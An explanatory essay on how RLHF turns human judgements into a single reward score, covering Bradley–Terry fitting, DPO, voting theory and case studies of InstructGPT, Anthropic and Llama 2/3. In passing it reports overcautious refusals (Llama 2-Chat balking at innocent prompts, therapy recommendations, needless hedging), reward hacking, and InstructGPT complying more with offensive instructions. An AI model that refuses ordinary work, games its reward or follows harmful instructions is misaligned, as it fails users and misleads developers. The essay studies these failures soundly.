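# Why commercial AI labs reduce human feedback to a single preference score

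## How human judgements become one number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their output. It became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and companies still use it as one stage in preparing the language models they sell. People can compare a model's answer with another answer, rate it on several qualities, correct it, or write down what is wrong with it. Most of this detail is usually lost by the time a judgement changes the model, leaving only a single score for each answer or a ranking from which developers fit one. Richer feedback keeps more detail, such as separate ratings, results from a list of criteria, edits or written comments.

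The reduction of human feedback to a single score follows partly from the mathematics of training and partly from companies' decisions. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

### The training loop

After its first training on web text, a language model only continues text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model. Given the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the model supplied the right name and then continued with governors, gambling laws and calendar facts. Developers therefore first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, then apply RLHF to the resulting model.

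1. The model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, produces two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A paid annotator reads them and picks the better one. This judgement is a preference comparison.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such judgements. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and an answer into one number.
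4. The policy answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model is there because annotators are slow and expensive, and the last step needs far more scores than people could supply. But it is only a stand-in. A policy that chases its scores hard enough will find answers that score well without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point, and the policy maximises

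average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved. Developers choose β. Suppose an update would raise the average reward by 2 and the distance by 10. With β at 0.1, the update gains 1 on balance, and with β at 0.3, it loses 1.

RLHF is now only part of this later training. Lambert divides the training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and by 2026 the leading models go through many rounds. Giving each answer a single number loses little when a question has a right answer, but it is a problem for preferences, because people want several things at once and do not all want the same things.

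### From votes to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives about 88%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The preferred answer isn't necessarily correct, since both answers may be wrong.

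To fit the scores, developers store each comparison as a chosen/rejected pair and minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores A higher than B by 1, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. The size of the gradient on the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the choice the annotator didn't make. This is 0.27 in the first case, which widens the gap, and 0.73 in the second, which narrows it, so labels the model rated less probable move the scores more. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as they can.

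Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains the policy directly on the chosen/rejected pairs. Lambert's early 2024 Interconnects essay, *Why reward models are key for alignment*, points out that DPO's loss is derived from the pairwise formula. Each answer still has a single implicit score, based on the ratio of its likelihood under the new policy to its likelihood under the old one.

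### What a 60/40 vote hides

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 60 choose A. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A is 60%, which requires a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Very different groups of annotators can produce the same score difference.

| The annotators | Score difference | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | Two people give different answers |
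|---|---|---|---|
| All of them lean slightly towards A | 0.41 | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 0.41 | 0% | 48% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% see no difference and guess | 0.41 | 40% | 48% |

In the top row, a company could reasonably treat the minority votes as noise. In the middle row, people fall into two camps, and any single answer will disappoint one of them. In the bottom row, most people do not care, but the interface made them pick.

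Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no amount of anonymous, forced-choice data can separate these cases. Asking the same annotator the same question again reveals the lasting disagreement, which is twice the gap between the last two columns of the table. Letting annotators abstain reveals the hidden ties. Researchers can separate all the cases only by doing both. The proof concerns what the data could show in principle, and the experiments use synthetic data, so the paper doesn't establish how often each case occurs among real annotators.

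In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, one annotator went through 750 comparisons twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time, while different annotators agreed with each other only 66.9% of the time on average. That looks more like the middle row than the top one. But the 89.7% comes from one person judging videos, and remembering the first pass would also raise it.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the best study for text, examined the individual labels behind two public datasets. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where all the preferences were slight. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length came up most often, in 38% and 44% of the sampled cases, and formatting and unclear prompts were also common. Factual mistakes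 and broken output accounted for 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement came from differences in taste or in how people read the prompt, so averaging the labels would not just remove error.

In theory, a reward model fitted to every vote would keep a trace of the disagreement, because a score difference of 0.41 is small. In practice, developers commonly store only the majority's choice, so a 60/40 split and a 100/0 split leave the same record. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and on all the individual labels, and both kinds separated the answers in disputed pairs about as decisively as in agreed ones. One model trained on majority-style labels scored the two answers 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed and 1.22 points apart where they diverged.

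Few public datasets keep each annotator's label, so few outsiders can check how individual judgements were combined. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes an attempt to compare groups of annotators. One well-known collection had a single participant per conversation, so no two people rated the same item. In the data that allowed a comparison, two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so a tie-breaking convention determines the "expert majority" on about half the items.

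Votes also leave out how much is at stake for each voter. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If, for example, eight users in ten lose 0.1 units of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and two in ten gain 10, mentioning it is worth an average of 1.92 units per user. The vote would still go 80/20 against, and the fitted score for mentioning the grant would be 1.39 lower than the score for leaving it out.

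Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in general that when the data omit something that influences the judgements, such as the annotator's income or instructions, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. Borda count is a respectable voting rule, but a company can end up using it without anyone there having chosen it. It also gives annotators who want to sway the result a reason to misreport their preferences. As an alternative, the researchers fit a range of possible scores to each answer, and a wide range is a sign of hidden conflict among the judgements.

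### When the qualities pull apart

Disagreement can arise inside one annotator's head as well. Suppose that somebody rates two answers from 1 to 5 on three qualities.

| | Correctness | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer B | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Turning several scores into one is called scalarisation, and the usual method is a weighted sum. With weights of 0.7 for correctness, 0.2 for warmth and 0.1 for brevity, A gets 4.1 and B gets 3.5. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the same ratings give A 3.2 and B 3.9, so B wins instead. If warmth and brevity have equal weights, A wins only when correctness has more than about 56% of the total weight. An annotator who says only "B is better" has applied some such weights without stating them, and nobody can work them out from that one choice.

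Conflicts of this sort are common in real data. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared human verdicts on the quality of about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts with a simple rule that the shorter summary is more concise. People preferred the longer summary in 60% of the pairs. Length is a crude measure of conciseness, but the figure gives an idea of how often a single verdict can hide a conflict between two qualities.

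With three answers, there may be no consistent order. Suppose the answers rank A, B, C for correctness, B, C, A for warmth, and C, A, B for brevity. An annotator who prefers whichever answer wins on more qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives this as the typical cause of cycles, with different qualities deciding different comparisons. Single scores cannot reproduce a cycle, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If each of the three preferences held two times out of three, the best Bradley–Terry fit would give all three answers the same score and predict a 50% chance of either answer winning each comparison. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which can represent a cycle because it scores a pair of answers together.

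### Five places where the reduction happens

Between an annotator's first impression and a model on sale, there are five points at which several pieces of information can become one.

1. **The annotator's judgement.** The interface asks only which answer is better, so the annotator does the weighing and the reasons go unrecorded.
2. **The stored label.** The annotator gives more than a winner, and the company discards the rest before training. In some early RLHF work, including Anthropic's, annotators placed their preference on an eight-point scale, which the researchers then cut down to chosen and rejected.
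3. **The reward model's output.** The labels may be detailed, but the model that learns from them gives out one number.
4. **The combined reward.** Several rewards exist, perhaps for helpfulness, safety and length, and developers add them up, often after rescaling them so that none swamps the rest.
5. **The launch decision.** The company has several candidate models and many measurements of each, and picks the one to release by a single headline figure, such as a place on a leaderboard or the result of an A/B test (a trial in which randomly chosen users get different versions and the company compares their behaviour).

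These points are partly independent. A company can collect five ratings per answer and discard four at point 2, or keep all five until point 4 and add them there. It can also train on one score and then consider a dozen measurements before launch. Information lost early is harder to recover. Developers who add up separate rewards can quickly try new weights, but if the annotators only recorded a winner, the company would have to pay for the annotation again.

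Point 2 is the odd one because the company has already paid for the information it discards. Lambert says the most common practice is to reduce each comparison to a winner and a loser, and that Meta tried including preference strength in the loss function for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3.

### What the mathematics forces

Each training step on a single model has to make one change to its weights, with one direction and one length, however many things the developers care about. Training does not need a single reward to do this, because several rewards can stay separate until the step itself, and there are different ways to derive a direction from them.

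The simplest method is a weighted sum with fixed weights, as in the example of the two answers. The developers choose the trade-off before training, and it stays the same throughout.

Another approach is to make answers as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score under a set ceiling. In a common version, the penalty for harm grows while the policy is over the ceiling and shrinks while it is under. At any moment the penalty works like a weight, but nobody has to guess its size beforehand. People choose the ceiling instead, which is more natural to debate.

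Other methods use the directions in which each goal would move the model's weights. Suppose a model has only two weights. Helpfulness improves fastest if they move by (1, 0), and safety improves fastest if they move by (−0.6, 0.8). If the developers care about helpfulness four times as much as safety, the weighted sum gives a step of (0.68, 0.16). To a first approximation, this step raises helpfulness by 0.68 but lowers safety by 0.28. A step of (0.4, 0.55), about equally long, would improve both, raising helpfulness by 0.40 and safety by 0.20.

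Chen and colleagues build on a method that searches near the weighted step for a direction that is better for the objective that would otherwise do worst. They cap each objective's influence on this correction at the weight the user gave it. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the summaries with 80% of the weight on quality, all the methods they tried improved quality, but only theirs also improved conciseness. Results on a safety dataset were more mixed, and a judge model preferred the rival methods' answers in some settings. The models are small and the gains come from the researchers' own tests, but they show that a fixed sum is not the only way to combine objectives. If two objectives pull in exactly opposite directions, no step improves both, so someone still has to choose between them.

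A lab can also postpone the choice by training several policies. In experiments with simulated robots, *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learned a separate reward model for each of several teachers who wanted different things. It then trained a set of policies, each with its own weights on the teachers, and let the user pick one. Every policy still learned from a weighted sum. A company that wants to sell one chatbot to everybody would also have to pick one policy, which would move the reduction from point 4 to point 5.

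A single number still has practical advantages. In the 2024 essay, Lambert argued that a reward model takes little compute to query, needs no prompting, and gives finer gradations than a verdict of good or bad. Standard algorithms also require a number to maximise. These conveniences are good reasons to use a single number in the last step of the process, but they do not explain why a company would discard a rating it already has on file.

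### The case for a single utility

A deeper defence of the single score comes from economics. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles and sure outcomes meet four conditions, called axioms, one number per outcome is enough to describe those preferences.

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
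- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble that offers A to the same gamble with B in its place.

The number is an outcome's utility to a person who always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, outcome B has a utility of 0.7 if the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. RLHF needs this kind of quantity because it trains the policy to maximise average reward, and an average makes sense only if the sizes of the differences between scores are meaningful.

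Labs, however, do not ask annotators about gambles. Bradley–Terry fitting infers the distance between two scores from how often people choose A over B, so it treats near-unanimity as a sign of a large difference in value. The Pell Grant example shows how poorly the level of agreement can match the size of that difference.

Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that essentially none of the axioms are true of preference data, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, have several dimensions, and can form cycles when the choices get complex. The support for this strong claim is uneven.

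The evidence on circular preferences is the most disputed. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that under the right experimental conditions people make intransitive choices in a consistent and predictable way. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reviewed the same data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence was still missing, since people who choose with some randomness will sometimes look intransitive. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed pairs of lotteries to bring out cycles and found that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations based on randomness. So cycles probably do occur in individuals, at least in experiments designed to produce them. Lotteries are a poor guide to how often they occur when annotators compare chatbot answers.

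Completeness looks weaker. *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* argues that it can fail with only two options, when a person has good grounds to prefer x to y and equally good grounds to prefer y to x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods with no common measure among the four main challenges to expected utility as a theory of how people ought to choose. An annotator may have no view on whether a kind answer with a small mistake is better than a curt answer without one, but a form with only two buttons will still record a preference.

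How the question is asked matters too. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, studied people who choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. They found that this happens mainly because people give more weight to the payoff when they name a price than when they choose, and that intransitive preferences could not adequately explain it. If something similar happens with chatbot answers, the same annotator could prefer one answer when comparing two side by side but rate the other higher when scoring them separately, and it would be unclear which result the "true" score should follow.

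The four axioms describe one person's preferences, but a reward model pools many people's, so the axioms would not be enough to justify a single score even if every annotator met them. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while satisfying a short list of fairness conditions. The theory therefore justifies using one number under conditions that companies' data do not meet. Lambert's book makes a more modest and better argument for the Bradley–Terry formula, that it is a useful approximation that often works well.

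### What would count as survival

Researchers have proposed many ways to use richer feedback, but a published method is weak evidence that any company relies on it. Richer feedback should meet three conditions to count as having lasted in production. The company should have collected it at scale as a regular part of its data work, used it to train a model that it released, and kept doing so in later versions. Meta's use of preference strength in its loss met the first two conditions, but Meta did not keep it in later versions.

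A case can pass this test and still end in a single score, for example if developers train separate rewards on separate ratings and add them together at point 4. It then helps to say how far the richer feedback got. Secrecy is a harder problem. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them, and companies with closed models publish even less. If a later technical report no longer mentions a kind of feedback, the company may have stopped using it or only stopped writing about it.

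## OpenAI's InstructGPT: twelve judgements collected, one ranking used for training

OpenAI published its early RLHF work in detail, including screenshots of the annotation forms. Its annotators recorded much more about each answer than OpenAI used to train the reward model.

### The 2020 summarisation study

OpenAI developed the method in a project on summarising Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI's annotators judged about 65,000 pairs of short summaries. An annotator first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story could easily miss. The annotator then compared the two and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. They could also explain their decision on the website.

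The reward model's loss, the Bradley–Terry loss for pairs, used only the winner of each comparison. The researchers used the confidence marks for quality control. For each annotator, they set a confidence threshold that gave about 80% agreement with the researchers' own judgements, and they used only comparisons above it to choose between reward models. They found that low-confidence comparisons were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. This doesn't settle whether they should count as much as confident ones.

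Much of the reduction happened earlier, when annotators chose between summaries. The researchers gave them six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style, and told them there were no hard rules for trading one off against another. One difficult post was by someone dreading a shopping trip for a wedding dress. Summary A mentioned doubts about trying on dresses that the writer had not quite expressed. Summary B was accurate but missed the general point. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. Recording only the winner would lose both the close vote and the conflict between accuracy and coverage that caused it. Usually there was no vote, because OpenAI collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Where three annotators had judged the same pair, taking the majority choice raised agreement with the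 researchers from 72% to 77%.

Annotators rated summaries separately for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, from 1 to 7, but OpenAI used these ratings only to test the models. The models trained on comparisons beat those trained only on human-written summaries on all four measures, with the largest gain in coverage. The larger comparison-trained model earned a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 20% for its supervised counterpart. This is good evidence for the single score, since the comparisons improved qualities that nobody had scored separately for training.

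However, the larger model's summaries were longer and so covered more, which explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model. The reward model also gave too much weight to length. When an annotator improved a summary with an edit that shortened it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. When the researchers trained policies hard enough against an earlier version of the reward model, the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less.

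Stiennon and colleagues say little about why they collected comparisons instead of ratings. They cite a 2019 paper on evaluating dialogue in a footnote to support the decision.

### What InstructGPT's annotators recorded

InstructGPT applied the recipe to nearly any written request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the annotation company Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers for a first round of supervised training, then judged the model's answers to 33,207 prompts, four fifths of them written by customers, to provide data for the reward model.

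The annotation form had two stages. The annotator went through the answers one at a time, rating each and ticking yes or no on a list of questions, and then ranked all the answers to that prompt on a final page. The researchers list twelve judgements of each answer, apart from the ranking:

| Subject | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | A rating from 1 to 7 |
| Doing the task (yes/no) | Fails to follow the instruction; satisfies a constraint in the instruction; hallucination (making up information); inappropriate for a customer assistant |
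| Harmful content (yes/no) | Sexual content; violent content; encourages or fails to discourage violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm; denigrates a protected class; harmful advice |
| Views (yes/no) | Expresses an opinion; expresses a moral judgement |

None of the twelve appears in the reward model's loss. For a prompt with K ranked answers, the loss is

loss = −(average over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs) ln P(higher-ranked answer preferred to lower-ranked answer)

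The loss is calculated from the prompt, the answers and their order. A pair from the top and bottom of a ranking counts as much as a pair of neighbours, so the loss does not directly record how much better one answer was than another. OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark answers of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties before training.

It is less clear how many ratings OpenAI had for the answers it trained on. Ouyang and colleagues describe the ratings as part of their evaluation, but also say that all their annotators used this form to label data. The training answers therefore probably had ratings too, though perhaps not all of them, since the questions changed during the project. For answers that had ratings, the reduction happened at point 2, the stored label.

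OpenAI did use ratings to train one commercial model, davinci-002. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained it on human-written examples and on model answers with high scores. For its successor, davinci-003, OpenAI switched to reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on comparisons. Even the earlier method needed only one number per answer, to decide which answers were good enough to imitate.

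### Why OpenAI used a ranking

Ouyang and colleagues say they used rankings to collect comparisons faster. Ranking four answers produces six pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. Over 33,207 prompts, that makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before removing ties. Most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money.

The extra pairs are less informative than the same number of independent judgements, because each answer appears in several pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training data and predicted new comparisons less accurately) after a single pass. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together, which also reduced computation because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

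This explains why OpenAI preferred rankings to separate pairwise choices, but not why it left out the ratings, which annotators filled in before they ranked anything. The researchers had considered other kinds of feedback, since both papers suggest that annotators could edit answers or comment on them in writing. One plausible reason for leaving out the ratings is that most of the yes/no problems came up too seldom to show a statistically significant difference between models, so a reward model would have had few examples to learn from. That would not apply to the overall quality rating, but such a rating adds less to a ranking than a separate label for, say, hallucination.

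When ranking outputs for training, annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests OpenAI reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". A model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests. The researchers noted that customers might need to adjust what the model refuses, because different applications carry different risks, and that the model might also learn to refuse innocent requests. They left these problems to future work.

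In the final tests, annotators usually had to favour the more truthful and harmless answer. They could favour the other one if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine or law. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could in principle learn a rule like this from rankings. But OpenAI's training rankings followed a different rule, and no one can work out from them how the answers would rank under the final-test rule without separate labels for harm.

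Some labels add little information, though, because annotators have to guess at them. Early in the project, annotators also had to say whether each answer was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped the question because it took too much guessing about how people would use the answer. Abusive text is harmful coming from a customer-service chatbot but useful to someone building an abuse filter, and annotators had only the prompt to tell them which use was intended. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones that annotators could answer from the text alone, such as whether it contained violent content.

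### What the results support

Annotators who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high for such a complex task, and it is close to the figures from the summarisation study. Annotators choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time. The same 72.6% would result if 84% of annotators favoured the same answer in every comparison, or if they were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI could not tell which pairs were contentious, because most comparisons had only one label.

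The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the annotators who supplied its training data, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. It predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would, which is a respectable result for a single score.

In the best-known result, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The figure was 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. Contractors who had not worked on the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the preferences of the people who produced that data. But GPT-3 had received neither the example answers nor the rankings, so the comparison with OpenAI's own supervised model is a fairer test of the rankings. InstructGPT won that comparison about 73% of the time. No comparison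 tested the single score against a reward built from the separate ratings, so these win rates are not evidence that the single score was the better choice.

InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on four of the yes/no questions. Its answers were more often suitable for a customer assistant, attempted the right task more often, and kept to stated constraints more often. It made up information in 21% of answers that should have used only the supplied text, against 41% for GPT-3. This again suggests that training on an overall judgement can improve several qualities at once. The summarisation study is stronger evidence because it compared the final models with supervised ones, whereas some of InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3 may come from the example answers rather than the rankings.

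Toxicity shows where the priority on helpfulness led. The researchers had the models complete sentences under different instructions and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. These are the averages for the largest models, with higher numbers meaning more toxic text:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
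| Be polite and respectful | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

InstructGPT became better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. The fault lies in how much weight annotators gave to harmlessness, since annotators who ranked harmless answers first could have produced a different model with the same loss function.

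A smaller problem may have the same cause. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspect they caused such hedging by telling annotators to reward humility about what the model knows. If so, the reward model learned to score hedging highly in general, and the developers had no separate hedging score whose weight they could reduce.

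### Anthropic's separate datasets

Anthropic tried to keep this conflict out of individual judgements by giving annotators two separate tasks, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). In one, they asked the model for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which the researchers then treated as the worse of the two. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

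The two sets conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained on only one systematically picked the wrong answers on the other, doing much worse than chance. Anthropic nevertheless trained one reward model on a mixture of the two and used its single score as the reward. The two sets were still distinct in the stored labels, but that distinction was lost at point 3, the reward model's output.

Large reward models performed well on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. When the researchers multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that the reward model may first classify the conversation and then score the answer accordingly. If so, one number can express a trade-off that changes with the situation, provided that the reward model can identify the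 situation well enough.

Keeping the data apart also made a fault easier to diagnose. Early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers tracked scores on the two kinds of prompt separately and found that they had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly corrected this. They traced the rest of the problem to the annotation task. Because annotators always picked the more harmful answer, the data contained plenty of behaviour to avoid but little guidance on what a thoughtful refusal looks like. Later in 2022, Anthropic used the split again for *Constitutional AI*, training its initial models on the helpfulness comparisons alone.

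Anthropic was less careful with preference strength. It used strength only to discard the weakest preferences, then counted the rest equally. Anthropic therefore placed a lot of trust in each label, even though its researchers agreed with their annotators only about 63% of the time.

Anthropic adopted some of OpenAI's training method mainly because of precedent. Bai and colleagues write that there is "no good reason" to use the reward model's score directly as the reward, and that they expect penalising bad answers more heavily might work better. They used the raw score anyway, for simplicity and because earlier work such as the summarisation study had done so.

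## Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3: richer labels tried, then simplified

Meta released two language models whose weights anyone could download, Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, and published a long technical paper on each. Meta used more than the winner of each comparison to train Llama 2. For Llama 3, it dropped some of that extra information, kept some in a weaker form and added a new kind of feedback.

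*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model and chose the better answer. They then marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". OpenAI had asked annotators to rank up to nine answers per prompt, but Meta used only two because it wanted as wide a range of prompts as possible.

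### Two reward models and a switch

Like Anthropic, Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately. Unlike Anthropic, it also trained two reward models, because it thought the tension between the goals might confuse a single one. Every answer therefore had a helpfulness score H and a safety score S, both between 0 and 1, and they stayed separate until point 4, the combined reward. There Meta used a switch:

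reward = S, if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if S < 0.15

reward = H, otherwise

Meta then converted the resulting score from a 0-to-1 scale to an unbounded one and standardised it, so that it would balance properly against the penalty for diverging from the starting model.

Unlike a weighted sum, this rule uses only one of the two scores as the reward. If an answer to an ordinary prompt has an H of 0.90, the reward is 0.90 when S is 0.16 but 0.14 when S is 0.14. Above the threshold, a higher S doesn't raise the reward. On tagged prompts, H is ignored, so a refusal with an S of 0.95 gets a higher reward than a useful and harmless answer with an S of 0.90. This may have contributed to a fault that Touvron and colleagues noticed as they added safety data. Llama 2-Chat, the chatbot version, became overly cautious with innocent prompts that contained alarming words,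 such as a request about a dessert called "sex in a pan".

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low. Without the tags on risky prompts, the threshold would have missed the other 45%.

Meta may not have needed two models. The helpfulness model, whose training mixture included some safety comparisons, agreed with annotators on 62.8% of safety pairs, compared with 64.5% for the safety model. The safety model, trained almost entirely on safety data, did much worse on helpfulness pairs, at 56.2% compared with the helpfulness model's 63.2%. One model trained on a good mixture of helpfulness and safety data might have nearly matched both, which would fit Anthropic's finding that large reward models perform well when trained on mixed data.

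Another label from the safety task was more valuable. Annotators recorded whether each answer was safe, which a comparison alone doesn't reveal. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the safety pairs and safe in 47%. Meta added a term to the safety model's loss that trained the model to distinguish safe from unsafe answers. The share of unsafe answers that scored below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. The switch depended on this kind of information because it used a fixed threshold, and Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

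### Preference strength as a margin

Meta also used preference strength in training. It subtracted a margin m from the score difference before calculating the loss:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m))]

Meta tried two sets of margins. The larger set was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The smaller set was a third of that. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one. With the larger margins, the results are:

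| Annotator's mark | Margin | Loss | Size of the gradient on the score difference | Difference needed for a loss of 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, in the ordinary loss | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Significantly better | 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 4 |

The ordinary loss is already fairly low for both pairs. With the margin, the loss pushes the two scores in the "significantly better" pair apart more than three times as hard, and keeps pushing until they are much further apart. The reward model still gives each answer a single number, so the strength of the preference affects only the spacing of the scores.

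Touvron and colleagues tested the margin on the helpfulness reward model. These are the percentages of pairs in which it agreed with the annotator:

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

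The average rose by about half a point, with a gain of 1.6 points on the clearest pairs, which the researchers considered the most important for improving the chatbot. The table has no error bars, but Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch for testing, 14,000 in all, so each average would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. Testing all three models on the same pairs makes the differences somewhat more reliable than this suggests, but the overall effect is small.

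As a side effect, the margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, splitting them into a high group and a low group. The larger margin made this split worse. The researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts and recommended more work on calibrating the scores.

### What changed in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta removed the margin because its researchers saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling". The paper gives no figures for this, and Meta made several other changes at the same time.

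| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Two, for helpfulness and safety | One, "covering different capabilities" |
| Strength in the loss | Margin | None |
| Strengths used in training | All four | The top two |
| Answers per prompt | Two | Two, or three with an edited answer |
| Final training method | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | DPO |

Annotators still chose among four strengths of preference, but Meta now used the label as a filter, training on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" and discarding the rest. It treated the remaining pairs equally regardless of preference strength, as Anthropic had in 2022.

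In a new step, annotators sometimes improved the answer they had chosen, either by rewriting it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Meta ranked the edited answer above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one, which gives three pairs instead of one.

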